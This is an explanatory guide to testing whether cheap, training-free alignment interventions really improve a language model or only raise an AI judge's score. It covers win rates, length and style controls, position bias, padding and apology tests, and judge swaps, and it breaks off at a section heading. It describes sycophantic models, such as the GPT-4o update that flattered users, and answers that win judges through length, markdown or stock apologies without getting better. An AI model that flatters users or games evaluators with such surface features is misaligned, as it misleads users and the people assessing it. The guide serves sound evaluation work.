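# How to tell whether a cheap alignment intervention improved the model or only the judge's verdict

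## What is a cheap alignment intervention, and what does a judge's score of it measure?

A training-free intervention changes a language model's prompt, activations, decoding or choice of answer without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Developers use such interventions to make a model more helpful, honest or safe, and so better aligned with what people want from it. The interventions are cheap because they require no retraining. To find out whether one has worked, evaluators compare the changed model with a baseline, the same model on the same prompts without the intervention. A second language model, the judge, usually makes the comparison. The judge's score can rise even when the answers are no better, so evaluators need further tests to find out whether the answers improved. Some of these tests cost almost nothing.

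### The interventions

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message, such as an instruction to admit uncertainty. The developer can also put worked examples there, usually a few questions with good answers, and the model continues in the same style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) combined the two in a method named URIAL, which puts a system prompt and three carefully styled examples, 671 words in all, before every question to a model that has had no instruction training. Examples can also target a single trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), worked examples were the strongest baseline against sycophancy and improved the measure by 13.4 percentage points on average.

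Activation steering works inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, its activations, and steering adds a fixed vector to that list. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built such a vector for the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a standard way, by recording activations when the model agreed with a user and when it disagreed, averaging each group and subtracting:

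*v* = mean(activations when disagreeing) − mean(activations when agreeing)

new activations = old activations + *α* × *v*

The number *α* sets the strength. Some newer methods find the vector by training it, but the model's own weights still stay put.

Best-of-n sampling draws *n* answers to one prompt and returns the one that a scoring model ranks highest; *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) classes it as a "generate-and-rank" method. In self-revision, the model criticises its draft and rewrites it, or stops partway, rates what it has written and goes back. Both methods need a lot of computation at run time. Generating sixteen candidate answers takes about sixteen times as much computation as generating one.

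*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the advantages of these methods. They need no training hardware and often no labelled data, developers can switch between them immediately, and most work on closed models that outsiders can reach only through prompts. Steering is an exception because it needs access to the model's activations. These methods are also quick to deploy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025). According to a company statement that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI changed the system prompt late that Sunday night and began fully reverting to the older version on Monday.

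### How a judge works

A request for advice has no answer key. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Generation to Judgment* that older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, do poorly on open-ended tasks. People can read the answers instead, but they are slow and expensive, and a developer who wrote a system prompt in ten minutes is unlikely to pay for a week of annotation. Developers therefore use a language model as the judge.

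The judge works in one of two main formats. In single-answer grading, it sees a prompt and one answer and returns a score. The scale runs from 1 to 10 in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) and from 0 to 4 in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026). In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and names the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences and may drift if the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments when there are many models to rank, but this hardly matters when the only comparison is with the baseline. Either format can include a correct solution for reference. On a set of mathematics questions, this cut the number of times GPT-4 judged a wrong answer to be correct from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

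The judge also receives a rubric that tells it what to value. In their pairwise rubric, Zheng and colleagues list "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", and a few lines later forbid the judge to let length influence the verdict. Those instructions are in tension, since detail takes words. The list omits honesty about disagreement, so a judge with this rubric could credit it only under another heading. Rubrics for the same quality also differ. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at three papers that tested judges for "fluency" on the same summarisation benchmark. Only one used the benchmark's own definition, and the scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100.

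The order of the answers also affects a judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Evaluators therefore either randomise the order or ask for a verdict in each order and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. The precaution is still necessary. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how far the share of wins for the first-placed answer differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

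The practice took its present form in June 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people. Arena-Hard followed in 2024. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it as 500 difficult prompts from a public voting site, with GPT-4 comparing each answer to one from a fixed baseline model. By 2026, Norman and colleagues could cite hundreds of documented commercial deployments of judges.

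They also collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and concluded that the 85% figure makes the judges look better than they are. A judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the gap between the two figures seems to come from ties, which the 85% figure excludes. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues had already reported 66% agreement, where random verdicts would give 33%. Correcting that for chance gives (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49.

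Repeating the judgment does not remove a judge's systematic error. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between random error, which makes a measurement unreliable, and systematic error, which makes it invalid. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the worst position bias in the 2026 study, was also the most repeatable, with a test–retest score of 0.992.

### The win rate and its standard error

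Pairwise verdicts add up to a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the changed answer to the baseline answer, with ties split:

*w* = (wins + ½ × ties) / *n*

A win rate of 50% means no preference either way. With no ties, the standard error is √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*), and the 95% interval runs about 1.96 standard errors to each side of *w*. (Ties narrow the interval a little. The term *w*(1 − *w*) then becomes (wins + ¼ × ties)/*n* − *w*².)

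The formula assumes that the *n* prompts are independent. Five rewordings of one question are not independent, and neither are two verdicts on the same pair of answers in opposite orders. An evaluator who counts them separately gets an interval that is too narrow. This mistake is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Treating each group of related prompts as one unit corrects the mistake.

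For single-answer scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt, then averaging the differences. An easy prompt raises both scores, and the subtraction cancels that effect. Sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores reduces the noise further. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), on a test of 164 problems, the two steps together reduce the standard error from about 4% to 1 or 2%.

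### What counts as an improvement

The intervention does not change the weights, so "the intervention improved the model" must be a claim about the model's answers. In this report, it means that a stated property of the answers improved over the baseline on a stated range of prompts.

Whether the steering vector worked depends on how the property is defined. Buchan tested the vector on pairs of opposite opinions. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, but it also fell by 14% on average for plainly correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. The vector worked if the property is "agrees with the user less", but if it is "agrees only when the user is right", the vector helped on some prompts and did harm on others. A test restricted to false statements of fact could not have shown this, because the unsteered model already rejected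 nearly all of them.

The range of test prompts can also decide the result. When *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, models without instruction training came close to their instruction-trained versions on the first question but did significantly worse on the follow-up. The suggested reason is that the examples in URIAL's prompt contained no follow-ups.

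The judged gain, by contrast, is the improvement over the baseline according to the judge, whatever its cause. As a rough model,

judged gain ≈ *a* × (change in the property) + *b* × (change in other things the judge rewards) + error

and a positive total is compatible with a first term of zero, or even a negative one. A judged gain can arise without a real one in several ways:

- The answers pick up surface features that the judge rewards, such as length, headings or a warm opening. With plain examples in its prompt, the model Llama-2-7b averaged 3.18 out of 5 in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*; with URIAL's styled ones it averaged 4.33, while the mean answer grew from 87 words to 200. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since the same model with no examples wrote 162 words and scored 2.90. The averages still leave open how much of the rise was substance and how much was styling.
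- The judge has a taste that other judges do not share, for instance for text from its own model family.
- Any change of the same kind would have had the same effect. A system prompt about anything at all might make a model write more formally. To guard against this in steering, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, include a control vector that they build from randomly sorted examples.
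- Someone tuned the intervention to the judge. For part of their study Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength by its average judged score on the evaluation prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that this may make the results optimistic.
- The gain is luck. Models sample their answers, so a second run of the same test gives a different score, and according to *evalci* (2026) the difference between two runs of one model can be larger than the published lead of one model over another.

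These can operate together, and alongside a genuine gain.

A separate problem arises when an intervention improves the intended property but makes something else worse. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, the strongest steering method raised expression of a target concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The same setting worsened eleven other measures, including fluency, knowledge and safety, by an average of 0.12 of their range. The gain is real, but a judge asked only about the target concept would miss these declines.

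### An invented example

Suppose a team wants its assistant to be more candid, and writes a system prompt asking it to say plainly when it disagrees with the user or is unsure. The team, its prompt and its figures are invented, but the experiment has real counterparts. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) ran thousands of prompts on nine models with an instruction to judge independently appended, and found that the instruction tended to lower sycophancy. A GPT-4-based judge labelled the answers to open-ended advice questions, and its labels matched human labels on 86.4% of a 500-answer sample. Another of their test sets contains only stories in which readers had found the narrator at fault, so a model that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score. Buchan's result is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

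In the invented example, the team collects 500 unrelated prompts and generates two answers to each, one with the new system prompt and one without it. A single judge compares each pair in random order and picks the changed answer on 300 prompts and the baseline answer on 200, with no ties. The win rate is 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 64%. The answers average 300 words with the new system prompt and 220 without it.

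This result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the judge had no preference, the number of wins would vary around 250 with a standard deviation of about 11, and 300 is almost four and a half standard deviations above that. This calculation assumes that the prompts are unrelated. If the team had used 100 situations, each worded five ways, with a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts on the same situation, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large and the interval would run from about 53% to 67%. It would still exclude 50%, but its lower end would be much closer to 50%.

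So this judge prefers the changed answers on prompts like these, by a net margin of 100 in 500. That doesn't show the answers are more candid, because the judge chose the better answer overall and nobody has measured candour. The changed answers are also 36% longer, which the team did not ask for. A candid answer may well need more words to explain a disagreement or spell out a doubt, but a judge that merely favours longer answers could have produced the same 300 wins.

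## Does the gain survive when length and style are held equal?

One sentence about length can produce a higher win rate than the invented team's 60%. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to "Answer with as much detail as possible" and compared the results with the same model's ordinary answers. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo also acting as judge, the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%. When the added sentence instead asked for concise answers that still contained everything necessary, the win rate was 22.9%, about 41 points lower. With neither sentence, the model would be compared with itself and score 50%.

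Both requests are training-free interventions, and neither gave the model new knowledge or made it more honest. To measure how much of the change in win rate came from length, Dubois and colleagues computed a length-controlled win rate, which is the win rate a fitted model predicts for answers of equal length. On this measure, GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank to 41.9% to 51.6%. The table shows how far each request moved four models from their ordinary win rates, in percentage points.

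| Model | Request for detail, raw | Request for detail, length-controlled | Request for brevity, raw | Request for brevity, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | +14.3 | +1.6 | −27.1 | −8.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +6.3 | −0.5 | −4.6 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | +7.4 | +3.6 | −6.4 | −8.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | +8.7 | +5.0 | −6.5 | −7.1 |

The control worked unevenly. Asking for detail gained Mixtral 6.3 points before control and nothing after it, but Claude 2.1 kept 5.0 of its 8.7 points. When asked for brevity, Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 lost slightly more after control than before. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still lost by 8 points. They may have left out something useful, or the control may have been too weak, and these figures fit either explanation.

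### How the length-controlled win rate works

The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. Such a regression predicts the log-odds of a win, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of winning. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 60% has log-odds of about 0.41. On this scale several influences can add up without pushing the predicted win rate below 0 or above 100%. Dubois and colleagues use three terms:

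log-odds of a win = *θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d*/*s*) + *ψ* × *γ*

The first term, *θ*, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. It is the quantity of interest.

In the length term, *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, and *s* is the standard deviation of those differences over all prompts. The tanh function maps *d*/*s* to a value between −1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and a difference of two becomes 0.96, so extra length counts for less as the difference grows. The coefficient *φ* measures how strongly the verdicts vary with length, and the regression estimates it separately for each model.

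In the last term, *γ* is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and *ψ* is how much the model's advantage depends on that difficulty. A baseline might be much better at code than at anything else. Dubois and colleagues estimate *γ* once, from the verdicts on more than 120 models, and reuse it. The term makes the other estimates more precise by accounting for some of the variation between prompts, but it doesn't correct any bias.

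To get the length-controlled win rate, they set *d* to zero, which removes the length term, turn the remaining log-odds back into a probability for each prompt, and average:

length-controlled win rate = mean of 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* + *ψγ*))

The result still behaves like a win rate: if one model scores 30% against another, the other scores 70% against it.

The team in the invented example can do the same with its 500 verdicts. It has only one comparison per prompt and no other models, so it can't estimate difficulty and leaves that term out. Suppose the fit gives

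log-odds = 0.12 + 0.60 × tanh(*d*/*s*)

The changed answers are 80 words longer on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 90 words and follow a bell curve, the mean of the tanh term is about 0.5. The average log-odds are then 0.12 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.42, which corresponds to the raw win rate of 60%. Setting the lengths equal removes the tanh term, which leaves log-odds of 0.12 and a win rate of about 53%.

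The standard error of that 0.12 is about 0.13, so the 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.37 in log-odds, or from about 47% to 59% as a win rate. This is wider than the raw interval of 56% to 64% because the changed answer was longer on about four prompts in five, so few pairs show directly what the judge does when the lengths match. Since the interval includes 50%, the team can no longer say that the judge prefers the new answers at equal length. It also can't attribute the whole gain to length, because the interval includes win rates as high as 59%.

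### When the correction gives too much credit

A length-controlled score is a prediction about answers the model did not write, and it can be badly wrong. Suppose someone cuts a model's answers down to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers all lose, but the regression attributes their losses to length and predicts that the model would have done very well at full length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

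Their remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the fit that grows with the square of the length coefficient *φ*. The regression then attributes poor results first to the model's general advantage *θ*, and only the remainder to length. The penalty reduced the score of the truncated answers to 12.2% and made almost no difference to ordinary models. The reduced score is still more than three times the raw figure, so anyone who sees a large upward correction should read some of the short answers before believing it.

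The AlpacaEval leaderboard also shows the effect of best-of-16 sampling, because it lists Samba-CoE-v0.2 with and without it. Sampling raised the raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 21.8% to 27.0%, and the length-controlled win rate from 27.6% to 31.5%. The selected answers were only 7% longer on average, and most of the gain remained after controlling for length. This makes length an unlikely explanation for the gain, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the selected answers.

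### Agreement with human rankings

Part of the original case for length control was that it brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to human opinion. Dubois and colleagues compared the benchmark's ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Length control raised the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement was modest (p = 0.07).

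Length control did not improve AlpacaEval's agreement with the Arena when Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) repeated the comparison in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, using 23 models and the April 2025 Arena ranking. The correlation was 0.761 for raw AlpacaEval and 0.746 for the length-controlled version. Every alignment benchmark they checked agreed with the Arena less than its makers had reported at release. They suggest that the stronger models in their set may be harder to rank.

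Arena-Hard's style-controlled score also agreed with the Arena slightly less than its raw score did, 0.882 against 0.905. These differences are small for 23 models, and one comparison went the other way. When Liu and colleagues averaged each AlpacaEval ranking with the ranking from IFEval, which checks instruction-following with rules instead of a judge, the length-controlled version agreed more with the Arena than the raw one did, 0.925 against 0.891.

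A controlled score is therefore not necessarily closer to what people think. This matters less for a test of a single intervention than for a leaderboard. The team in the invented example needs to know whether its gain depends on the extra 80 words, not how 23 models rank. The experiment with GPT-4 Turbo shows how large that dependence can be.

### Formatting and tone

The same regression can include any feature that an evaluator can count. In August 2024 the researchers who ran Chatbot Arena added four of them to its ranking, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains: answer length, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in markdown, the simple markup that models use for formatting. The Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression in which each model has a strength and the log-odds that A beats B are the difference between their strengths. Style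 control adds a term for each feature, computed as

(feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

and then normalised. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens, the word pieces that models read and write, hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but it matters a great deal between answers of 20 and 40.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. In an otherwise even contest, one more unit of the length feature raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to have more lists. An evaluator who controls for only one feature can therefore attribute another feature's effect to it.

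Several models' ranks changed substantially once the regression included all four features. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th.

In April 2025 the site's operators, by then named LMArena, added controls for emoji and tone. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one. Emoji had almost no effect, and length still had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.238. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suggests that some users had asked the model to insult them.

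When the ranking adjusted for tone and style, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell and Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama model had already dropped from second place to fifth under style control alone, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. LMArena also promised to test the public version. Part of the Llama model's original rank came from its writing style, which the public version did not necessarily share.

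The operators are still extending the method. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two terms added in May 2026. One controls for a bias towards the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage models had when a model from the same organisation had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

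Tone may work against the invented team. LMArena classes "slightly dismissive" or "mildly critical" answers as negative in tone, and an assistant that plainly tells users it disagrees will sometimes sound like that. Negative answers beat neutral ones only 36% of the time. If the team's judge also tends to favor neutral answers over negative ones, the new prompt's length helps it and its tone hurts it, so controlling for both could move the estimate in either direction.

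The Arena's coefficients describe human voters, though, whose preferences can differ from a model judge's. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a 12.9% preference for longer answers among people and a 17.3% preference among model judges. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the coefficients again for the judge in use.

### Padding, truncation and apologies

A regression estimates the effect of length from answers that also differ in many other ways. Changing only the length is more direct. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. Five judges then compared each original with its padded version. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so a judge unaffected by padding scores 0.

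The scores were −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, −0.04 for GPT-4o, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B. With 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 0.28, depending on how many verdicts were ties. The bias toward padding in Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore clear. Claude's score suggests that it penalises padding, but this may be chance.

A judge that scores near 0 might be unable to tell the answers apart. To rule that out, Soumik took 25 thorough answers and cut each to about 40% of its length, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude, chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases, so those two could evidently recognise useful length.

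Formatting had a larger effect than padding on nearly every judge. Soumik showed the judges the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and their scores in favour of markdown were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Among the Arena's human voters, formatting had mattered much less than length. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped somewhat, reducing Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.60. Stripping the markdown from both answers before judging is more reliable, and a short script can do it. Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform before comparing models.

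Safety judges respond to different features. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested eleven judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test they put a stock apology in front of an answer, changed nothing else, and asked which of the two versions was safer. The correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points and GPT-4o by 83. Command R favoured the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference.

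The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the two answers came from different models and only one model's answers received the apology. The apology still raised that model's safety win rate by 10 points or more with five of the eleven judges, and by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo. Lengthening the answers without changing their meaning moved the win rate by 2 points at most. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that earlier studies of length bias often lengthened answers in ways that could also change their quality.

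A system prompt that makes a model apologise more could raise its safety score substantially without making the rest of each answer any less harmful, and a control for length would not catch this. An evaluator can add an apology term to the regression or remove stock openings from both sets of answers. Choosing a judge that agrees well with people is not enough. The larger judges agreed with human annotators more often than the smaller ones, but were not consistently better at ignoring irrelevant wording. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that responds only to apologies will agree with people too.

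All of these judges are now some generations old, and even the direction of the bias differed among them, so their scores are a poor guide to the judge a team uses today. The tests are easy to repeat, and 50 padded answers cost very little.

### Length can be part of the improvement

The main objection to length control is that length is a mediator, meaning that the intervention changes length, which in turn changes the judge's score. When a candid answer explains why the user is wrong, the explanation makes the answer both longer and better. Holding length equal can remove the benefit of that explanation from the comparison, along with any credit the judge gives for length alone.

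Dubois and colleagues describe their estimate as a direct effect, meaning the part of the model's advantage that is not due to length. They list as a limitation their assumption that we want to compare answers as if they were equally long. That assumption is sensible for a leaderboard that people try to climb by writing more. It is harder to justify for an intervention that works by getting the model to explain itself, because explanations add length.

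*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that more informative answers are usually longer, and its researchers measured the judges' bias towards length and informativeness separately. But an answer can also be longer without being more informative. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge compared a newly trained model's written reasoning with another model's on problems that both had solved. The new model won 82.7% of the comparisons in which its reasoning was much shorter and 20.0% of those in which it was much longer. The researchers suggest that the extra length often came from wandering or failed attempts. On such a task, controlling for length would remove a penalty that the longer reasoning may have deserved.

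The regression has a related weakness, because it estimates the length coefficient by comparing prompts where the changed answer grew a lot with prompts where it grew little. In the invented example, the answers probably grew most where the user was mistaken and the model said so. If the judge preferred those answers for their explanations, the regression would attribute that preference to length. If half of the 0.60 coefficient arose this way, the correction should remove only half of the length term, leaving log-odds of 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27 and a win rate of about 57%. The 500 verdicts alone can't show how much of the coefficient is due to length itself. LMSYS acknowledges the same problem in the Arena's data, giving the example of a worked explanation that makes an answer both longer and better, and proposes randomised trials as the solution.

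A padding test is a small trial of this kind. Another model pads the baseline answers from 220 words to 300 without adding content, and the judge compares them with the originals. If the coefficient of 0.60 reflects only a preference for length, an 80-word difference gives tanh(80/90) = 0.71, and 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.43, so the padded answers should win about 60% of the time. If they do, length alone is enough to explain the original result. If they win only about half the time, the coefficient probably reflects something that came with the extra words. That result would be weaker evidence than a 60% win rate, because the judge might favor length but penalize obvious filler, and the two effects could cancel.

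Some effects remain after controlling for length. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but its estimates of how much judges favour their own model family barely changed when the researchers added a length term for each judge. By contrast, in a steering experiment in Jisun's *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (2026), a drop in a judge's empathy scores was largely due to length.

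### Other ways to hold length equal

Regression uses every prompt and estimates what the judge would prefer if the lengths matched and nothing else changed. The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the length effect and, when one set of answers is nearly always longer, on extrapolation. The alternatives make fewer such assumptions, but each estimates something slightly different.

The simplest method is to keep only the pairs whose answers already have similar lengths. In the invented example, about 75 of the 500 pairs would differ by no more than 25 words. The win rate on those pairs can be calculated without a statistical model, but its 95% interval would extend about 11 points to each side. This selection also changes which prompts are measured. Where the new prompt added few words, it may also have added little candour, perhaps because the user was right and there was nothing to dispute.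 The matched pairs would then leave out the prompts on which the intervention had an effect, and a 50% win rate on them would be weak evidence about the rest.

A variant keeps all the pairs, computes separate win rates for pairs where the model's answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, and averages the two. Dubois and colleagues compared this "length-balanced" win rate with their regression. It changed more in response to requests for detail or brevity, and their truncation trick raised it by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. When one of the two groups is small, a few unusual answers can determine the result.

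The team could also generate new answers under a length limit, adding an instruction such as "answer in about 220 words" to both the candour prompt and the baseline prompt. The judge then compares answers the models wrote to that length. This estimates the effect of the candour prompt when the model has to leave something else out to make room for its objections. That is the right estimate for a product with a word limit, but it may understate the benefit for a product without one. The team still has to check average lengths, because models do not follow length instructions exactly. The instruction can also change the content of an answer. In a separate run, the team could ask the baseline for 300 words to see whether the candour prompt does better than the same amount of extra text.

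The last method has another model rewrite both answers to the same length, format and tone before the judge sees them. This estimates how much of the advantage lies in content that survives rewriting. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model for the opposite purpose, to make answers longer or change their emotional tone. It required that the rewriting not change whether an answer is correct and that it preserve the meaning as far as possible, and the same condition applies here. This is hard to guarantee when testing for candour. A rewriter asked for a uniform, neutral tone may delete "I'm not sure about this" as a matter of style, removing what made the answer candid. It might also correct mistakes in the weaker answer. Someone has to check for both problems by reading a sample of the rewritten pairs next to the originals.

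The invented team's best next step is probably the run under a length limit. It takes 1,000 new answers and 500 new verdicts, and it tests the candour prompt at the length users already get. If the new prompt still wins about 60% of comparisons, extra length is no longer a plausible explanation for the gain. If it wins about half, the team has to decide whether the longer answers are worth their 80 extra words, and a padding test would show how far to trust this judge's verdicts on that question.

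## Does a different judge reach the same verdict?

A judge may favour a way of arguing or a turn of phrase that nobody thought to measure, and controls for length and style would not correct for it. Evaluators can look for such preferences with a judge swap, in which a different judge scores the same answers. If the gain depends on one judge's preferences, it should shrink when the judge changes.

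The evaluator first saves both sets of answers and sends exactly those texts to every judge. If the second judge saw new answers, a different verdict could come from the new sample rather than the new judge. After that, it helps to change one thing at a time, starting with the order of the two answers, then the wording of the rubric, the judge's version, its model family, and finally the kind of instrument, such as a trained classifier in place of a language model. Switching straight to an unrelated judge can show that the verdicts differ but gives little idea why.

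The judges' raw replies should be saved too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026), an audit of judge replacement, reports that when pairs of judges debated their verdicts, accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But the program had counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A and kept no record of which ones they were, so the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from the debate. Misread replies can also make a replacement judge appear to disagree with the original. Two judges should therefore be compared only on prompts where both gave a readable verdict.

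### Reversing the order

You can test a judge's consistency without a new judge by reversing the order of the two answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four open families this way, using pairs of answers from those same families to 194 prompts. The judge named a different winner after the reversal on 55.4% of pairs, with rates ranging from 42.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 78.8% for Gemma 2.

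Random error alone cannot produce a rate above 50%. Suppose a judge has a settled preference and picks the preferred answer with probability *p* each time. Its two verdicts conflict when it picks that answer once and the other answer once:

reversal rate from random error = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q*. It names different winners whenever it picks the same position twice:

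reversal rate from position = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

With *q* = 0.88 this gives 0.79, which matches Gemma's rate. Most of Gemma's verdicts could then reflect position alone.

The judges in the July audit did better. Qwen3-1.7B reversed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models reversed between 11.7% and 14.7%. The newest MiniMax model, M2.7, was at the upper end of that range.

Counting a pair as a tie when the judge's verdict reverses with the answer order keeps position bias from creating a false gain, but it also shrinks a real one. If a judge reverses on 40% of pairs and prefers the changed answer on 60% of the rest, the win rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%. Two judges that prefer the changed answer equally often on the pairs they don't reverse can therefore give different win rates if one reverses more often, so the reversal rate belongs next to each win rate.

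### Rewording the rubric

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models rubrics of three lengths. In one task, the models judged whether an answer to a difficult exam question matched the known solution. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, though this figure may be too high because the study took the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed. A longer rubric hardly changed the judges' accuracy, but it did change which mistakes they made. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest rubric and 52.4% with the longest.

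In another task, the judges rated how toxic a sentence was. Changing only the numerical scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points, after conversion to a scale from 1 to 7. A scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the differences, probably because the judges took zero to mean "neutral" when it was supposed to mean moderately toxic. The judges' ranking by agreement with people also depended on the rubric and scale. GLM-5.3 ranked first of the ten models in four of the twelve combinations, and as low as ninth in two others.

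A stricter rubric lowers the scores of both the changed and baseline answers, so comparing them cancels much of the effect. Strictness matters more when the intervention moves answers closer to or further from the pass mark. An answer that admits doubt about a date might pass under a short rubric but fail under one that requires a definite reply. If a gain appears under only one of two reasonable wordings of the rubric, the evaluator has to decide which wording describes the property the intervention was supposed to improve.

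### A new version of the same judge

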